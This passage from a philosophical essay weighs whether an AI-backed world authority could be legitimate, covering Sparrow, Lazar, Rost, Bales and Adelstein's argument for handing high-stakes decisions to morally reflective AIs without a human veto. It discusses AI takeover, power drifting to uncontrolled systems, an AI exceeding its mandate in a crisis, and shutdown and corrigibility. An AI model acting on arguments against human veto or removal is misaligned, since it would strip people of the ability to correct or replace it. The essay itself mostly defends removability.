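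Under the fair play theory, whether the farmer treats his neighbours unfairly by keeping his heirloom weapon depends on how the peace is kept. If peace lasts because people everywhere have given up their weapons, he is taking advantage of neighbours who handed in their own heirlooms. But if machines would keep the peace whether or not people cooperated, the neighbours' sacrifice achieves nothing, and there is no joint scheme for him to cheat. An authority that needs less help from its subjects is therefore less able to justify itself by appealing to fairness among them.

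Raz's test also gives different results for the farmer and his neighbours. The farmer knows that his rifle doesn't fire, so the order may not bind him, but it binds people who wrongly think their guns are harmless. The authority has its best claim to obedience on subjects such as epidemics and air traffic, where AI could greatly outperform people and few people care about deciding for themselves.

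An instrumentalist has to compare the authority with what would otherwise have happened. The doubled incomes do very little to justify the authority, because some elected governments have also doubled incomes. The peace is much stronger support, because at least one country has been at war in every year since 1945. The instrumentalist case therefore depends mostly on whether a body that people had authorized could have kept the same peace.

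Because the authority rules the whole world, the verdict may also differ from country to country. It replaced a working democracy in Denmark and a dictatorship in North Korea. Buchanan's rule against deposing legitimate governments prohibits the first takeover, but probably not the second. Twenty years later the difference is smaller, because both peoples live in peace under a ruler they cannot remove, and both could presumably run an election.

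Of these theories, only Hobbes's gives the authority an unconditional claim to stay in power. This is a serious gap because a ruler that is permitted to use force but has no claim to stay must let other people organize to replace it.

### Sparrow on friendly AI

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that once computers took control, people would survive only if the computers let them, and might, with luck, become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's idea of domination to argue that even becoming pets would be disastrous. The AI-backed authority's subjects have their personal freedoms only while it allows them, just as a pet may roam the house only while its owner allows it.

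Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. He argues that people must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A superintelligence could defeat any such attempt, so people would still depend on its goodwill.

The harder case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He answers that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. He adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

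Sparrow's argument works only if the AI can choose to harm people. A dam could drown the town below it, but the townspeople are not its slaves, because a dam cannot choose. An AI that could not choose to harm people would be more like the dam than like a master. Sparrow reasonably doubts that anyone could prove an AI is incapable of that choice. His argument applies more easily to the test case than to his own, because the founders are human and can certainly change their minds.

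Sparrow's argument doesn't show how much freedom is worth. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, though he insists on regarding the prospect as a threat. If the alternative were extinction, most people would probably agree, but they would still have reason to want their freedom back afterwards.

### Lazar's three questions

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks three separate questions about any power to govern: what a ruler uses it for, how the ruler uses it, and who is entitled to hold it. He thinks the people subject to the power must authorize it through democratic procedures.

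The AI-backed authority does well on what power is used for, at least if the doubled incomes reached most people. It could meet some of the requirements for how power is used by publishing its rules, applying them consistently and letting people appeal against its decisions. But Lazar also requires that people be able to replace those in power who fail to meet expectations, and nobody can replace the authority. It fails completely on who holds power, because nobody authorized it.

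Lazar illustrates that last question with Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks the board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it has no right to govern because the company alone decided to give it power. Unlike Facebook users, who can leave the platform, the AI-backed authority's subjects have nowhere else to go.

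An instrumentalist will object that Lazar assumes what he needs to prove. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022), he denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to power, and says he is assuming that authority should come from democratic authorization. His three questions sort the complaints against a ruler, but they cannot by themselves show that each complaint is sound. Lazar accepts that a good enough end could make unauthorized power permissible, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, and even then a moral objection would remain. So the authority's defenders would have to show that the world could not have had peace by agreement.

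Lazar imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time in a virtual world and software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, so nobody needs a duty to obey. But people can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which acts are possible. Lazar concludes that the right to govern corresponds to a duty not to resist or interfere, whereas Simmons thought it corresponded to a duty to obey.

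The conclusion goes too far. A right to govern may involve no duty of obedience where disobedience is impossible, but it could still involve one where people can disobey. The farmer has hidden his rifle, so whether he has such a duty remains open. Even so, Pre-Emptopolis shows how the dispute would change if the authority's machines could find and remove every gun. It would no longer matter whether the farmer ought to hand his over, but it would matter a great deal whether he and his neighbours may try to replace the people who control the machines.

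### Rost on rulers whom people cannot understand

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable understanding. People can follow a judge's reasoning in a 200-page opinion if they work hard enough, because they think in the same general way as the judge. They might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning even if it showed them every step.

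Rost tests this on a case much friendlier than the AI-backed authority. A superintelligent system has a narrow constitutional job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and then judges it by six standards:

| Standard | What it requires | What Rost finds |
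|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces penalties | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control what it does | Fails, and needs new theory |
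| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government survives if the system breaks down | Fails, but several AI systems that check one another might help |

The checks on a ruler are more likely to fail together if they all depend on people understanding what a superintelligence is doing. A central bank may reason in ways few outsiders understand, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. Suppose a government is subject to three independent checks, and each misses one abuse in five. All three will miss the same abuse less than 1 per cent of the time. But if all three depend on understanding the superintelligence, an abuse that gets past one is likely to get past the others, and the chance that all three miss it may be close to 20 per cent.

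Rost thinks Raz's theory offers the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, because people can judge a ruler's record without understanding its reasoning. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might influence the measures people judge it by. Rost finds a similar problem for instrumentalists, who need an independent way to tell good results from bad, but the AI may be the only one able to tell whether a measure captures what people value.

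These worries are weaker about war than about most things, because people can count the dead without help. But nobody can observe what would have happened over those twenty years without the authority, so the worries are stronger about the claim that peace required it.

Rost also says that an AI would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. However, people don't need to follow its reasoning on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Two countries might fail for decades to find a border they can both accept. If an AI proposes one, they can decide whether to accept it without understanding how the AI found it. A superintelligence restricted to such problems could be very useful and still leave people in control. Rost similarly suggests that an AI should govern only where people can judge the results.

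Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn rule by a superintelligence. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and an algorithm used in criminal sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between institutions, but it gives an instrumentalist no reason to accept them. Better technology might make Rost's system easier to correct, but not the AI-backed authority. That authority has no override and no mandate to renew, so its subjects couldn't dismiss it even if they understood everything it did.

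### The case for morally reflective AI

The best recent defence of rule by AI is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for the research organization Forethought by the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and sometimes change their minds. He expects such systems to be wiser and more virtuous than people, and to decide fast enough to cope with rapid technological change.

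The essay sets demanding conditions to be met before a handover. There should be strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want and intelligent enough for the job. They should also have proved themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

Adelstein's main reply to the charge of disenfranchisement is that almost all future beings with feelings will probably be digital minds (conscious computer programs). If people stay in control, they may neglect those minds on an enormous scale. If digital minds get political rights instead, they will eventually outvote people. The essay also proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI decides what to do with the rest of the universe.

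This is a serious reply if such minds come to exist, because a system that excluded most conscious beings would hardly be a democracy. But somebody has to decide how many digital minds to create. If a company made ten for every human being, humans would have about 9 per cent of the votes. Whoever controlled the copying could then control the elections, so people would need legitimate rules for creating digital minds before they could rely on a vote that included them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes tight regulation of who may create AI, but the regulator would also need a right to govern.

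Adelstein also denies that people should keep a veto, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would play worse if a beginner could veto his moves. The comparison works for individual decisions on which everyone shares the same aim, such as winning a chess game, but people disagree about what a good society is. A power to dismiss a ruler also interferes much less than a veto over each of its decisions. A club can let its chess coach choose every move in training and still decide once a year whether to keep the coach.

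Adelstein's essay does not defend anything like the AI-backed authority's takeover. To prevent power grabs, it suggests an international project to build the AI, or a rule that rival companies' systems must agree before they act. But Adelstein also argues that the stakes may be large enough to outweigh the loss of people's say, and that argument applies however the AI came to power. A small group that accepted the argument could use it to justify ignoring a public that refused.

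### Whether people or machines rule

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes AI systems that seize power for themselves from people who use AI to seize it. The founders of the AI-backed authority used AI to seize power, but they may not stay in control for twenty years. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) suggests that an AI system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control. If the founders come to approve whatever their systems recommend because they cannot follow the reasoning, power may pass to the systems without anyone deciding that it should.

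Kolodny's complaint is about inferiority to other people, so it would matter to him if the founders died without heirs and their AI went on governing by the same rules. The farmer could no longer make that complaint, because no human being would stand above him. If inferiority were the only thing wrong with unauthorized rule, he would have no complaint left, which would be odd because he would have no more control over the rules than before. The domination complaint still applies if the AI is an agent, and the self-determination complaint applies either way, because the people are not governing themselves.

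Bales calls humanity disenfranchised if human beings no longer influence how civilization develops. A human dictator's whims still count as human influence, so the founders' rule does not disenfranchise humanity in his sense. The founders' deaths make things worse in this respect, because rule by the AI alone does disenfranchise humanity. Bales uses a separate term, incapacitation, for losing the ability to build a good life, and the authority's subjects keep that ability under either ruler.

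Rule by machine may also leave nobody accountable for a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of "governance by no one" where automated systems give no reasons, have no identifiable author and offer no real chance of reconsideration. It focuses mainly on the risk that people will stop regarding such systems as legitimate. But someone wrongly refused a licence by a machine has a complaint even if everyone else trusts the machine.

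However, as Alexander argued, a well-meaning AI could be safer than one that obeys bad people, and the founders may have grudges or ambitious children. Instrumentalists would prefer whichever ruler is likely to govern better, but they need evidence about both to decide.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the alternative was a war that would have killed most people. Nearly all the theories would then allow the founders to disarm the governments, as in Wellman's case of a stranger who will die unless someone takes a car without asking. But the founders would need good evidence that the war was coming and that nothing gentler would prevent it. They have an obvious motive to believe both, and if they succeed, the war won't happen, so nobody will see whether they were right. The danger also doesn't explain why they should run the schools or set taxes. If the farmer's rifle worked,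 the emergency might justify taking it, but it would not oblige him to accept the founders as his government for twenty years.

Suppose there was no such war, but people can dismiss the authority. This answers much of the complaint about domination, as long as their power to dismiss it is real. A court that the founders appointed would not be enough, and neither would a vote that their machines could ignore. If people had a safe and regular way to remove the authority and didn't use it, that would also begin to resemble tacit consent. Brilmayer's window washer is still a problem, because the authority would have proposed the terms. The founders could meet that objection by letting an independent assembly write the terms.

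A free vote after ten years is harder to add on its own, because winning it could give the authority a right to govern only if the voters could also have dismissed it. If they could, and could vote again later, the authority would have that right from the vote onward. But a worldwide majority would not settle the matter for every country, because a small country that voted heavily against the authority could complain, like the Libyans in Stilz's example, that larger populations had outvoted it.

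Finally, suppose that the founders promised to step down after five years and did not. Consent theorists would treat any consent that depended on the promise as expired, or as void from the start if the founders never meant to keep it. Other theories can also object if people gave something up because of the promise. For example, some generals who would otherwise have fought might have surrendered peacefully, which would have helped keep the takeover nearly bloodless. An instrumentalist would treat the broken promise mainly as evidence that the founders will abandon a public commitment when it becomes inconvenient, so people should trust their other commitments less, including the one to respect personal freedoms.

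### Temporary power from necessity

A middle position is possible between the view that good results legitimate the authority and the view that only prior consent can. On this view, necessity can justify taking the power needed to prevent a disaster while the danger lasts, but whoever takes it must seek authorization as soon as people can give or refuse it. Lazar's remarks on rare emergencies and Estlund's example of the flight attendant after a plane crash both lend some support to this position.

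On this position, the founders have only part of the right to rule. They may use force to disarm dangerous armies, and other people must not obstruct that work. But the founders gain no general power to give orders and no claim to remain once the work is done.

Rome had an office of roughly this kind. According to Rost, the Romans could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months, with orders to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But others had appointed him, and he lived among people who could punish him if he stayed. Julius Caesar had an army loyal to him, and in 44 BC he became dictator for life. The AI-backed authority resembles Caesar more than Cincinnatus, since nobody appointed it or can punish it.

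Emergency rulers also tend to find new emergencies. Rost cites work by the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that the means of ending emergency powers are usually weaker than the means of granting them. He adds that a highly capable AI might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it solved the crisis. The founders should therefore announce an end date before they have any successes to point to, and someone else should judge whether the danger has passed. Mill's defence of the East India Company included neither safeguard. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly proposes making new arrangements for global government explicitly temporary.

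The founders' best objection is that the danger never passes. If they leave, countries may rearm and fight the war after all. But this shows only that somebody must control the weapons, and an elected body could take over the machines. The founders could also hand back taxes, schools and courts at once and keep only weapons inspection until a vote.

The position is hardest to defend if voters would choose to rearm. The founders would then have to either allow a serious risk of war or overrule the people whose authorization they were supposed to seek. The reasoning that justified disarmament would justify continuing it if the war would probably kill most of humanity, but not if voters only wanted an army strong enough to deter their neighbours, as most countries have had for centuries.

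### Why instrumentalists may want a ruler they can remove

Being able to remove a ruler matters even to someone who cares only about results, because a good ruler can turn bad and small yearly risks add up. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the authority turns harmful, through a change of heart, a bad successor or a fault in its AI. The chance that it turns harmful at some point in a century is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

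Twenty years of good outcomes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. An authority with a 1 per cent risk of turning harmful each year has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record over twenty years, but one with a 5 per cent yearly risk still has a 36 per cent chance. A clean record is therefore only a little more than twice as likely under the safer authority. At a 5 per cent yearly risk, an authority is almost certain to turn harmful within a century.

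Now suppose people can dismiss the authority, and nine times out of ten they do so before it does lasting damage. The yearly risk of lasting damage falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the risk over a century from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. An instrumentalist would give up a good deal of economic growth for that reduction.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. That suits human rulers, who grow old, quarrel and die, but it might not suit an AI whose aims never changed. If those aims were harmful, the AI would probably have shown it within twenty years, especially since a ruler that nobody can remove has little reason to pretend. The risk would then fall with each good year. But the Forethought essay recommends AI systems that keep revising their values, and a ruler whose values can change may stop being good after any number of good years.

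People with the power to dismiss a ruler can also make mistakes, and might remove an excellent one because of a bad harvest or a clever lie. Forethought's podcast interview with Adelstein covered whether a handover should be reversible, or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog says an early handover should ideally be reversible, but doubts that starting with human control is any safer than starting with AI control, since power could pass in either direction.

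People who are in control can hand power to an AI next year if waiting proves to be a mistake, but once they hand it over, they may be unable to take it back. Similarly, voters who wrongly dismiss a good ruler can usually bring it back at the next election, but subjects stuck with a bad ruler may never get to vote it out. The exception is a dismissal that would itself cause a catastrophe, such as switching off the only system that prevents a nuclear war. An instrumentalist could reasonably make that system hard to switch off while insisting that people be able to replace whoever governs everything else.
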